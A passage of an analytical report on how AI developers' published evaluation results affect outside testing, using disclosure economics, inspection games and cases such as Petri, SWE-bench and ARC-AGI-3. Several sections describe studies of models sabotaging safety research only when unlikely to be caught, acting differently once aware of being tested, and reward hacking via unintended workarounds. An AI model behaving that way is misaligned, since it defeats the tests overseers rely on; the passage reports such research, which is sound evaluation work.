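A smaller saving might not be enough. In this example, the cost per unit has to fall by roughly half, to about 0.02, for the evaluator to test as much as it would have without the report. Cheaper tools can also make an all-or-nothing test worth running again, as can reusing a test the evaluator has already built.

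Petri is a recent example of a developer's tool that outsiders have used. Anthropic released it for free in October 2025, along with results from 14 models. The tester writes a short description of a situation. One AI model, the auditor, then plays the user and simulates any software the tested model is supposed to be working with, so the tester doesn't have to build each environment by hand. Another model reads the conversation and scores it for behaviour such as deception.

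The UK's AISI used Petri to study whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested three Claude models, one before its release, and OpenAI's GPT-5, and found no confirmed sabotage. They warned that a model might sabotage research only when confident it wouldn't be caught, so the tests could have missed it.

Petri is free, but the AISI team still had to do some work of its own. It found that Petri's simulations were often unrealistic, with suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake responses. A model that realises it is being tested may behave differently, so the team reverse-engineered Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and built a more realistic simulation of it on top of Petri. When the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare conversations from the two versions, it picked the original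 Petri as more like a test 74% of the time.

AISI's work also helped Anthropic improve Petri. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) adopted the AISI team's distinction between two kinds of clues that a model is being tested: those that come from the task itself and those that come from a badly simulated environment. Removing clues from the task might change what the test measures, so Anthropic concentrated on the environment. Its changes led to a median 47% reduction in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested. Anthropic had also used AISI's work earlier, when it built Petri on Inspect, AISI's public testing framework.

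In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an evaluation non-profit, partly so that people would see its results as neutral. Independent researchers have used Petri to evaluate the safety of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and others have tested the tool itself. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports that at least one of Petri's 38 default scores, a general rating of how concerning a model's behaviour is, reliably distinguished safe models from versions with their safety training removed.

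These cases show that outsiders can use a developer's tool to investigate their own questions, including questions about a competitor's models, but not that Petri increased the amount of outside testing. AISI already had its own framework and staff, and might have studied sabotage without Petri.

Cheap tests may also provide less information than their number suggests. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for reward hacking, which in their tests meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. They changed the material they gave the auditor but not the tested models. In one pairing of auditor and tested model, giving the auditor real software to draw on lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 on a ten-point scale. In another, giving it records of the tested model's earlier behaviour raised the score from 1.7 to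 6.1. Most of that kind of increase also appeared when the auditor saw only the summary of a related benchmark.

Running the same set-up more often doesn't reduce this kind of error. If the choice of set-up alone adds an error with a precision of 3, one set-up can never provide more than three units of information, no matter how many runs the evaluator does. The evaluator in the cost example would need at least three independent set-ups to reach seven units.

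## Selective and inflated reports, and the incentive to check them

An evaluator that trusts a report too much does too little testing and also gives the published figure too much weight. Suppose, as before, that prior knowledge has a precision of 1, testing costs 0.04 per unit, and the evaluator aims for a total precision of 5. It thinks the developer's figure has a precision of 4, so it runs no tests and expects an error variance of 1/5, or 0.20.

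The figure's precision is really 1. The evaluator's estimate puts a weight of 0.2 on prior knowledge and 0.8 on the figure, and each of them has an error variance of 1. The variance of the estimate is therefore

0.2² × 1 + 0.8² × 1 = 0.68

If the developer had published nothing, the evaluator would have done four units of testing and reached a variance of 0.20. With the published figure, its typical error in the cyber example is more than 16 percentage points, but it believes the error is about 9. Most of the harm comes from the tests it didn't run. An evaluator that weighted the figure correctly but still ran no tests would have a variance of 0.50, and the wrong weights add another 0.18.

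Doubting a figure too much harms accuracy less than trusting it too much. If the figure's precision is 4 and the evaluator thinks it is 1, the evaluator does three unnecessary units of testing, at a cost of 0.12. Its variance is then 0.17, slightly lower than it expected. If the capability is dangerous, it is probably better to waste some staff time than to trust the figure too much.

A figure can also be precise and biased. Suppose the precision really is 4, but the developer has inflated the figure by 10 points. The evaluator's estimate is then off by 8 points on average, and re-running the developer's test in the same way won't reveal the error. A result is "inflated" here if it makes a model look better than the evidence supports, so an inflated coding score is too high and an inflated estimate of danger is too low.

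Readers may also overrate a report because they think an outsider has vouched for it. METR had to explain in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described its early work on those models as informal pilots and said it had never claimed to provide meaningful oversight.

### Why silence should be bad news

A developer can publish only true results and still mislead people by leaving out the unfavorable ones. In theory, this shouldn't work on careful readers. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of someone selling boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and can't lie, but may be vague. If the seller labels a box "at least six", buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven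 would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If a box has no label, buyers should assume it is empty.

Suppose every developer has run a certain safety test, and their scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning safer. Readers at first assume that a developer that publishes nothing has an average score of 50, so every developer with a score above 50 publishes. The silent ones now average 25, so readers lower their estimate to 25, and every developer above 25 publishes too. This continues until every developer with a score above zero has published. Economists call this process "unravelling".

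Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman with several pieces of evidence about a product. He also considers a buyer who can take in only some of them. The salesman then reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a developer has run ten tests, with scores of 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95, and its system card has room for four. If it reports the best four, they average 80, while all ten average 50. A reader who takes the four as typical will overestimate the average by 30 points, but one who knows there were ten tests, and assumes the other six scores are spread evenly between 0 and 65, will estimate about 52.

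Both economists assume that the seller can't lie. Grossman limits this part of his argument to claims that buyers can easily verify after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasts these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. A score on a public benchmark is closer to the diamond's weight, at least once outsiders can use the model, while a developer's statement that its safeguards are adequate is closer to the doctor's claim.

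### Tests that may never have happened

Unravelling also requires readers to know that the developer has a result. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't damage the business. One answer is that investors often can't tell whether a manager has any information, so a manager with bad news can appear to have no news.

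Suppose 75 out of 100 developers have run the safety test and 25 haven't, and that true scores in both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 100. In equilibrium, developers with a score above 33 publish it, and 50 developers stay silent. Half of the silent developers never ran the test, and would average 50 if they did. The other half are hiding scores that average about 17. Readers can't tell the two groups apart, so their best estimate for any silent developer is 33. Even readers who reason perfectly will therefore think a developer hiding a score of 10 is considerably safer than it is.

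If 96 of the 100 developers had run the test, the cutoff would fall from 33 to about 17. A missing result therefore suggests a lower score when most developers run the test. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye similarly found that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to find out whether a firm has information.

If a system card contains nothing about attacks on hospital networks, the developer may never have run such a test. It may also have run one and withheld the result, either because it disliked the result or because the details would help attackers. A common list of expected tests would make these cases easier to distinguish, but the field doesn't have one. *Audit Cards* (2025) names the lack of reporting standards as a barrier to transparency.

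A result can go unreported even when it is good. Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog (2018) describes research in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and the restaurants with the best hygiene ratings didn't display them. A developer might similarly leave out a test that every recent model passes easily.

In practice, people seem to be too trusting when information is withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which one player could reveal or withhold a number and another had to guess it. Players revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many guessers weren't suspicious enough of withheld numbers unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of system cards rarely get that feedback, because they seldom find out what a developer left out.

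In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) model investors who don't know whether a firm's manager has information but have some evidence of their own about the firm. The better their evidence, the more easily they can tell whether a silent manager is hiding something, so the manager discloses more. Outside tests can provide similar evidence about AI systems, which would mean that testing encourages developers to publish, just as publishing encourages testing. But the effect reverses when everyone knows that the manager has the information and publishing it is costly. Well-informed, risk-averse investors then mark down a silent firm less, so it has less reason to pay the cost. Redactions in a risk report resemble this case, because readers can see that the developer has information it isn't publishing.

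Readers may also learn from how a developer responds to an outside test. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) describes managers who release information only after investors have independently learned bad news, to show that things aren't as bad as investors feared. In the example above, a developer hiding a score of 20 would gain by publishing it if an outside test suggested a score of 5. Readers could then infer that the developer had been withholding the score, unless it had run its own test since the outside one.

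All these models assume that the developer either has a result or doesn't. Real developers choose what to test, and one that expects an embarrassing result can skip the test and have nothing to withhold. Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* raises a related worry about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Its author expects that focusing transparency on them would make developers' staff less likely to look for evidence of risk, but adds that something might suppress that search either way.

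### An inspection game

So far, misplaced trust in a report has only reduced outside testing. But a published claim also gives outsiders something to check, and they may gain from showing it is wrong. Economists analyse such situations as inspection games.

Suppose a developer can report its results honestly or inflate them. If it inflates them, it gains 1 point if nobody notices and loses 4 if an evaluator catches it. The evaluator loses 1 point by checking, but a check always detects inflation, and finding any earns the evaluator 10 points. The evaluator has to decide whether to check without knowing whether the report is honest.

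| Developer | Evaluator | Developer's payoff | Evaluator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflates | Checks | −4 | 9 |
| Inflates | Doesn't check | 1 | 0 |
| Reports honestly | Checks | 0 | −1 |
| Reports honestly | Doesn't check | 0 | 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the evaluator never checked, the developer would always inflate its reports, which would make checking worthwhile. But constant checking would keep the developer honest, and the checks would then be a waste of time. In equilibrium, each player is unpredictable enough that the other can't gain by changing its behaviour.

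If the evaluator checks with probability p, inflation earns the developer (1 − p) − 4p on average. When p = 0.2, this is zero, which is also what honesty earns. If the developer inflates with probability r, a check earns the evaluator 10r − 1 on average, which is zero when r = 0.1. The evaluator therefore checks one report in five, the developer inflates one in ten, and 8% of reports are inflated without being caught.

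Checking can't disappear in this game, because reports that nobody checked would soon be worth checking. The basic model lacks this effect because the report's precision doesn't depend on whether anyone checks it. But the game doesn't show that outside testing rises overall, since an evaluator might still drop more new tests than the number of checks it adds.

If a check costs half as much, the share of inflated reports falls from 10% to 5%, but the evaluator still checks one report in five. If instead the developer's loss from exposure rises from 4 to 9, the evaluator checks only one report in ten, and the share of inflated reports stays at 10%. Counting checks would therefore not reveal that cheaper checking had reduced inflation.

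Real checks can miss inflation, especially if the evaluator reuses the developer's test, along with its errors. If a check detects inflation only half the time, the evaluator has to check 40% of reports to deter the developer, and inflation doubles to 20%.

### When exposure costs nothing

This result depends heavily on the developer's loss of 4. If a developer caught inflating lost only the gain of 1, it would have no reason to be honest unless it were certain that someone would check. The evaluator would have to check every report, and even then the developer would be no worse off for trying to inflate.

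The outcome is worse still if nobody acts on what the evaluator finds. The developer keeps its gain of 1 even after being exposed, so it always inflates. The finding is probably also worth much less than 10 to the evaluator, and if it is worth less than the cost of a check, the evaluator stops checking and the inflation continues. The same happens if an accurate correction is worth 10 to the public but the evaluator gets almost none of that value in funding or reputation.

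Damages for withholding information don't necessarily increase disclosure. *Optimal Disclosure Decisions When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure* (Dye, 2015) models a seller who may have to compensate buyers if an investigator discovers that he withheld information. For a wide range of parameter values, higher damages lead the seller to disclose less, because buyers who expect compensation will pay more when he says nothing. Readers of system cards don't receive damages, so this effect shouldn't apply to AI developers. But Dye also finds that when damages are proportional to the overpayment and the expected penalty is smaller than the overpayment, a seller who considers the damages makes the same choice as one who ignores them. A developer that expects only a small penalty for withholding a bad result might also act as if there were no penalty.

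It isn't clear how much being caught publishing selective or inflated results harms AI developers. A headline score spreads on release day, when attention is greatest, and an outside check may take weeks. An evaluator that depends on a developer for early access to its next model may also hesitate to embarrass the developer.

### Changing the set-up on SWE-bench

Checks are harder when evaluators can't tell an inflated score from one produced under different conditions. For example, developers reported scores for years on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for models to fix, but they didn't all run it the same way. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) had presented the benchmark as a more reliable version of an earlier one, with problems that people had checked.

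Anthropic changed its set-up several times. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 problems and gave it a planning tool as well as a command line and a file editor. For Claude 4, it used all 500 problems, removed the planning tool and turned off reasoning. It averaged five runs for Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 runs. For Opus 4.7, it went back to five runs, at maximum reasoning effort. OpenAI was more consistent, but from o3-mini onwards it used only 477 of the problems, so its scores weren't strictly comparable with Anthropic's. Google averaged ten runs for Gemini 3.

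Some of these changes matter more than others. Averaging more runs reduces random error but doesn't systematically raise or lower the score. For a model that solves 80% of the problems, chance gives a single run a typical error of at most 1.8 points. Averaging five runs cuts this to 0.8, and averaging 25 cuts it to about 0.4, so Anthropic lost little precision by going back to five.

Leaving out problems can shift the score. A model that solves 80% of OpenAI's 477 problems would score between about 76% and 81% on the full 500, depending on how many of the missing 23 it solved. Changes to tools and reasoning can also shift the score, and nobody can tell by how much without running the model both with and without them.

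Developers have ordinary reasons for such changes. A problem may not run properly on their systems, and technical failures just before a launch can spoil some runs. Models also work best with the tools they trained on, so giving every model the same tools isn't obviously fairer. None of the changes shows that a developer picked a set-up because it gave a higher score.

Readers can't rule out that a developer published only its best result, which inflates a score even when each result is honest. Suppose a developer tries several equally reasonable set-ups, each of which shifts the score up or down by a typical 3 points. The published score will be about 1.7 points too high on average if the developer reports the better of two, and about 3.5 points too high if it reports the best of five. The developer could avoid most of this suspicion by choosing the set-up before seeing any scores, or by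 publishing all the scores.

OpenAI eventually stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that some models had seen the problems during training, which helped them pass tests that demanded details missing from the problem descriptions. Higher scores therefore increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. It seems unlikely that OpenAI was hiding a poor result, though a reader who treats every missing score as bad news would suspect it. OpenAI gave its reasons in public and recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, on which its own models weren't leading. The newsletter Latent Space pointed out that even Google's Gemini 3 did better on it than OpenAI's GPT-5 models.

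The replacement, SWE-bench Pro, also has problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions, which makes scores too low, while others accept incomplete ones, which makes scores too high. An evaluator therefore can't simply adjust every published score in the same direction.

Outside evaluators have tried to make the scores comparable by running the tests themselves. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, tests every model with the same simple command-line software instead of each developer's own set-up. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that this was done to make the comparison fair. CAIS also fixed some faults in the public testing framework it used. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes another independent set-up, with a prompt similar to Anthropic's.

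CAIS's scores help readers compare models, but they are weak evidence that developers inflate theirs. If CAIS reports a lower score for a model than its developer did, the developer may have exaggerated, or the model may need better tools than CAIS gave it. An outsider would also have to re-run the developer's set-up to tell which.

### Reading system cards critically

Critics can do some of the most useful checks without running a model. They can check whether a system card's conclusions follow from its results, whether something else could explain those results, and whether the developer tested the same model it released. A benchmark's creators can judge whether the developer has interpreted the score sensibly. These checks take time and expertise, but no special access.

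*Notes on Claude 4 System Card* is a review by an outside reader with experience of conventional system audits. One set of findings in the card came from an early version of the model that was much too willing to follow harmful instructions, a fault Anthropic had not yet fixed. The reader argues that when an audit finds many obvious problems, nobody has time to look for the subtle ones. If so, the tests on the early version may reveal little about subtler faults in the finished model. The reader is unsure whether lessons from ordinary audits apply to AI.

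Criticism like this produces no new measurements, so a count of outside tests would not include it, but it can still make people better informed. In the example at the start of this section, suppose a critic convinces the evaluator that the developer's figure has a precision of 1, not 4. Correcting the weights immediately lowers the error variance from 0.68 to 0.50. The evaluator then realises it has three more units of testing to do, and doing them lowers the variance to 0.20.

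Critics can discourage publication if they treat every mistake as dishonesty. OpenAI's correction of Astra's health scores, for example, concerned a wrongly configured test. A developer that expects the same punishment for an honest error as for inflation may publish less. It may also see that a rival with no system card attracts less criticism than one with a flawed card. Critics can reduce the temptation to withhold a card by asking that rival for the same information.

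## Shared methods and pressure to agree

An evaluator that copies the method in a developer's published report also copies the method's faults. It can then test as much as it did before the report came out and still add much less to what the public knows.

Suppose two tests measure the same thing, each with a precision of one, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. This is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of the two results has an error variance of (1 + ρ)/2 times that of a single test, so the pair is worth

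2 / (1 + ρ)

independent tests. That is 2 when ρ = 0, but 1.33 when ρ = 0.5 and only 1.11 when ρ = 0.8. The second test takes the same number of weeks in every case. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, even ten tests are worth only 1.22.

Seeing the second test can make a reader's estimate less accurate if the reader overlooks the correlation. Suppose prior knowledge, the developer's report and the outside test each have a precision of one, which in the cyber example means a typical error of 20 percentage points. The outside test uses the developer's method, and ρ = 0.8. A reader who thinks all three are independent gives each a weight of one third and expects a typical error of 11.5 points. The typical error is actually 14.3 points, slightly more than the 14.1 the reader would have had without the outside test.

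The evaluator can make the same mistake when it chooses a method. In this example, a test with a new method would reduce the squared error by 0.17, about six times as much as a test with the borrowed method, which would reduce it by less than 0.03 even if readers weighted it correctly. An evaluator that thinks the errors are independent whichever method it uses will choose the cheaper test.

A shared method is much more useful for comparing models than for measuring what any one model can do. If its faults raise or lower two models' scores by similar amounts, those errors mostly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. When the errors in the two scores have a correlation of 0.8, the difference has only a fifth of the error variance it would have if they were unrelated. An evaluator that ranks models therefore has a good reason to test them all in the same way, even if readers learn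 little about each model's abilities.

### Two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. A model gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score on the same games was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

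The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing a model's memory. For Astra, these features preserve its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
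|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness moved the Provider Adapter score by 36 to 81 points, compared with about three points at most for changing the reasoning effort.

The second harness followed a complaint from OpenAI, whose earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% on the benchmark's leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI then recommended comparing models with tests that use its settings.

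One reason for ARC Prize's plain harness is that a custom harness can supply skill that the model lacks. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepted that OpenAI's settings were different. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he would still rule out harnesses built for the benchmark but would allow general settings that any customer can use. He saw "a potential parity issue" if developers used different settings, but thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now publishes both results. OpenAI's post may have prompted that, but Chollet said the two organisations had already discussed the settings at length.

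The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other developers' models under equal conditions, while the 99.9% score is closer to what a customer can get from Astra. If the test measured a dangerous capability, the higher score would be more worrying, since an attacker would presumably use the best harness available. The formula for correlated errors applies only when someone uses both results to answer the same question.

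If ARC Prize had dropped its own harness and used only OpenAI's settings, it would have found a score of nearly 100%, and readers might have taken this as independent confirmation. The test would not have shown how heavily the score depends on how Astra manages its memory. But if ARC Prize had kept only the Standard harness, readers would have badly underestimated what customers can do with the model.

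Having two scores for the same model also led to mistaken comparisons. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how journalists, including the site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

Both harnesses also use the same games, so any error that comes from the games affects both scores, and rerunning ARC-AGI-3 on either harness would not reveal it. For example, a developer could train a model on similar puzzles. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, nearly four times the previous record. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 made much smaller gains over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus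 5 did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on that type of puzzle, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

### When evaluators want to match each other

Evaluators with entirely separate methods can still publish similar numbers if they don't want to stand out. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled people who want to be right about an unknown fact but also want to act like everyone else. Each person sees a public signal with precision α (here, the developer's report) and a private signal with precision β (an evaluator's own tests). The weight each person puts on matching others, r, runs from 0 for someone who cares only about accuracy towards 1 for someone who cares only about agreement.

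An evaluator in this model publishes a figure equal to

(1 − r) × its best estimate of the truth + r × its best guess of the others' average figure

The report helps with both parts, because the others have read it too. The evaluator's own tests help it predict the others only to the extent that they have found the same thing. It therefore relies on the report more than accuracy alone would justify. If everyone reasons this way, the weight that each evaluator puts on its own evidence is

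β(1 − r) / (α + β(1 − r))

When the report and the tests are equally precise (α = β = 1), evaluators who care only about accuracy give the test results a weight of 1/2. This weight falls to 1/3 when r = 0.5, even though the evaluators have done the same tests and learned the same things.

A more precise report can then make the published figures less accurate. In Morris and Shin's model, slightly improving the report does this when

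α < β(2r − 1)(1 − r)

This can happen only if r is above 0.5. Even at r = 0.75, where the condition is easiest to meet, each evaluator's own evidence must be more than eight times as precise as the report. The table uses r = 0.75 and private evidence with a precision of 16. It leaves out prior knowledge, which would count as part of the public signal because everyone shares it.

| Report's precision | Weight on own evidence | Typical error of published figures | Typical error if evaluators cared only about accuracy |
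|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 0.67 | 5.8 points | 4.7 points |
| 8 | 0.33 | 5.0 points | 4.1 points |
| 16 | 0.20 | 4.1 points | 3.5 points |

The report does the most harm at a precision of 2. At that level, it is poor evidence compared with what each evaluator already has, but evaluators all move towards it because everyone has seen it.

People took Morris and Shin's result as an argument against openness, especially by central banks. Svensson (2005), in a reply with the same main title, *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the result supports openness. He pointed out that more public information does harm only in very special circumstances. He also found that people are better off with a public signal as precise as their private information than with no public signal. The last row of the table is an example. Morris, Shin and Tong's response,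 also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, called Svensson's comment an important contribution and described the original result as showing what could happen "in principle".

Svensson's objection seems to apply to AI too. An outside evaluator with a few days of access is unlikely to have evidence eight times as precise as the developer's. It might have such evidence on a question that the system card covers in one vague sentence, but that sentence would do harm only if evaluators also had a strong wish to agree with each other.

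Readers can also lose information when evaluators have no wish to match the developer's figure. Suppose many evaluators each run an independent test as precise as the developer's, and each publishes the average of its own result and the developer's figure. Each average is a sensible estimate, but if the developer's figure is 20 points too high, the published figures will be about 10 points too high on average, however many evaluators there are. With r = 0.5, they would be about 13 points too high. A reader who had the evaluators' separate test results could average those instead, and the errors would largely cancel.

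### Matching and the amount of testing

In Morris and Shin's model, people receive their private evidence without effort. If gathering it takes effort, wanting to match others also gives them less reason to do so. An evaluator that plans to stay close to the developer's report has little use for a precise result of its own.

The basic model, with prior knowledge of precision 1 and testing at a cost of 0.04 per unit, shows how much difference this makes. With many evaluators that want to match each other, Ui's more general formula gives

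x = 1/√c − (1 + q)/(1 − r)

where x is each evaluator's testing, c is the cost per unit and q is the report's precision. At r = 0 this is the earlier formula, in which each unit of the report displaces one unit of testing. At r = 0.5 it displaces two.

| Report's precision | Testing, r = 0 | Total precision, r = 0 | Testing, r = 0.5 | Total precision, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
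| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Total precision can now fall even without all-or-nothing tests or entry costs. Ui's paper on flexible information gathering uses a different measure of information and similarly finds that more public information reduces total information if and only if people want to match each other.

When r = 0.5, a report of precision 1 raises the typical error of the published figures from 10.6 to 12 points. In the model's units, the squared error rises by 0.08, but testing costs fall by the same amount. The public therefore loses overall if it values accuracy any more than the basic model assumes, as seems likely when the capability being tested is dangerous.

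As Ui summarises a result by Colombo, Femminis and Pavan, publishing is less valuable than it would be with a fixed amount of private information if and only if people gather too little of it to begin with. A report that led evaluators to test less would save money if they were duplicating each other's work, but it would make the shortage worse if they were already testing too little for the public's good.

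Ui's two papers reach different conclusions about how easily a report does harm. In his paper on optimal disclosure, people choose how precise their evidence about the unknown fact is, and more public information can reduce welfare only if the wish to match is stronger than Morris and Shin's model requires. In this model, a policymaker who doesn't know the cost of private information and prepares for the worst case should always want more precise public information. In the paper on flexible information gathering, the cost of private information depends on how much uncertainty it removes, and a weaker wish to match is enough for more public information to reduce welfare. Even then, publishing nothing is never the best policy.

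### Why an evaluator might want to agree

AI evaluators could have several reasons to want to agree with one another, but no published study appears to measure how strongly they want to, so there is no value of r to put into these formulas.

Reputation could push an evaluator toward agreement or away from it. An evaluator whose number is far from everyone else's will have to explain the difference, and people may assume that the evaluator made a mistake. But an evaluator can also become well known by showing that an accepted figure is wrong. In the model, a wish to stand out corresponds to a negative r. At r = −0.5, with equally precise evidence, an evaluator gives its own tests a weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5. Each unit of the developer's report then displaces only two thirds of a unit of testing.

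An evaluator that needs permission to test a developer's next model has a reason to match that developer's results, separate from any wish to match other evaluators. Suppose it cares equally about being accurate and staying close to the developer's figure, and its own tests are as precise as the developer's. It then gives its own tests a weight of 1/4, compared with 1/3 if it wanted to match other evaluators instead.

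ARC Prize accepts donations and computing credits from AI developers and signs confidentiality agreements with some of them. It says in its testing policy that sponsors have no influence over what it tests, how it tests or when it publishes, and it sets a 30-day limit for publishing results on newly released models. On OpenAI's launch page for Astra, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calls the model the best the foundation has ever tested. ARC Prize still published the 62.7% next to the 99.9% and declined to call Astra a human-level general intelligence. This is only one case, and a less established evaluator might have found it harder to do the same.

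The need for comparable results puts more pressure on an evaluator's methods than on its conclusions. Readers want to know how a new model compares with the last one, and they can't learn that from a test nobody else uses. If enough evaluators follow OpenAI's advice and adopt its settings, their results will be easier to compare with OpenAI's and with each other's. But those results will also share any errors the settings cause, even if no evaluator cares whether its results match anyone else's.

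### Seeing the number first

An evaluator may drift towards a number it has already seen even if it has no wish to agree with anyone, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If the drift comes from wanting to match other results, it should stop when nobody will compare the evaluator's figure with others. Anchoring would continue even then, unless the evaluator finished its work before seeing the developer's figure.

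Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale studied anchoring among professionals in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987). They had 21 estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, tour a house and estimate its value. The agents received identical information packets except for the listing price, which was $65,900 for some and $83,900 for others. The first group's valuations averaged $67,811 and the second's $75,190, a difference equal to 41% of the gap between the listing prices. For business students with no real estate experience, the figure was 48%. Few of the agents mentioned the listing price when they explained their valuations.

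The sample was small, and the agents may have been right to give the listing price some weight, since it is evidence of what a house is worth. A developer's figure is evidence too. But if an evaluator uses that figure without noticing and presents the result as its own measurement, readers will count the figure twice.

Running a benchmark that a computer marks leaves less room for judgement than valuing a house, but evaluators still have to decide when their set-up is working. An evaluator who gets 40% where the developer reported 70% will probably look for a bug, while one who gets 70% may stop looking. Suppose the true figure is 60%. An evaluator with a sound set-up gets 60%, searches for a bug and finds none. Another, whose set-up has a bug that adds ten points, gets 70% and publishes it. Errors that bring a result into line with the developer's figure are therefore the most likely to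 go unnoticed.

OpenAI's work on ARC-AGI-3 began this way, with a score so low that it puzzled its staff. They found a real problem with the settings, but might not have looked for one if Sol had scored 38% at the start. Developers do sometimes question high scores, as OpenAI did with Astra's perfect result on ExploitBench.

Suppose an evaluator's published figure drifts towards the developer's as far as the estate agents' valuations did towards the listing price, and that the two tests were equally precise. A reader who averages the two published figures, thinking they are independent, gives about 70% of the weight to the developer's result and only 30% to the evaluator's test. If each test result is typically off by 20 points, the reader's average is off by 15.3 points, instead of the 14.1 it would be if the figures were independent. The published figures are also 41% closer together than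 the test results were, so the reader will probably trust them more.

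## What financial disclosure shows

We have to measure how much less research people do when more information becomes public, because no formula can settle it. The best measurements come from financial markets, and the closest thing to an experiment began in April 1993, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) started putting company filings online through a system called EDGAR.

The filings were already public, but they were hard to get. *The Real Effects of Modern Information Technologies* (Goldstein, Yang and Zuo, 2020) describes how the SEC kept one or two paper copies in each of three reading rooms, in Washington, New York and Chicago, where files often went missing. Investors could also use a commercial database, but one vendor charged $125 a month, plus $39 an hour and fees for every search and line of data.

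The SEC moved firms onto EDGAR, its electronic filing system, in ten groups, starting with the largest firms and finishing in May 1996. For three years, economists could compare firms that were on EDGAR with firms still waiting to join. Any other cause of the differences they found would have had to affect each group at about the time that group joined.

### What managers learn from share prices

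In *More is Less* (2021), Bird, Karolyi and colleagues used this schedule to study whether managers learned less from share prices once their firms' filings were online. A manager knows her own firm's costs and orders, but investors may know more about its competitors or customers. When investors trade on what they know, the price moves, and the manager can learn from it. In 2020, for example, the owner of the New York Stock Exchange dropped its pursuit of eBay after news of its interest sent its own share price down 10.5%. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Dark Side of Information Dissemination* (2021), managers say in surveys that such feedback is one of the main reasons they watch their share price.

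Bird and colleagues call what managers already know "internal information" and everything else "external information". EDGAR made internal information much easier for investors to get. They expected investors to respond by gathering less external information, which would leave managers with less to learn from the stock price.

The researchers couldn't observe investors' research directly, so they measured how strongly firms' investment responded to Tobin's q, the market value of a firm divided by the cost of replacing its assets. A high q suggests that investors expect the firm to find profitable uses for more capital. A manager should invest more when a rise in q reflects information she didn't have, but if it reflects only what she already knew, she has probably acted on it already.

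Investment-q sensitivity, or how strongly a firm's investment responds to changes in q, fell by 36.9% after the firm's filings went online. If a given rise in q had previously come with an extra $10 million of investment, it now came with about $6.3 million.

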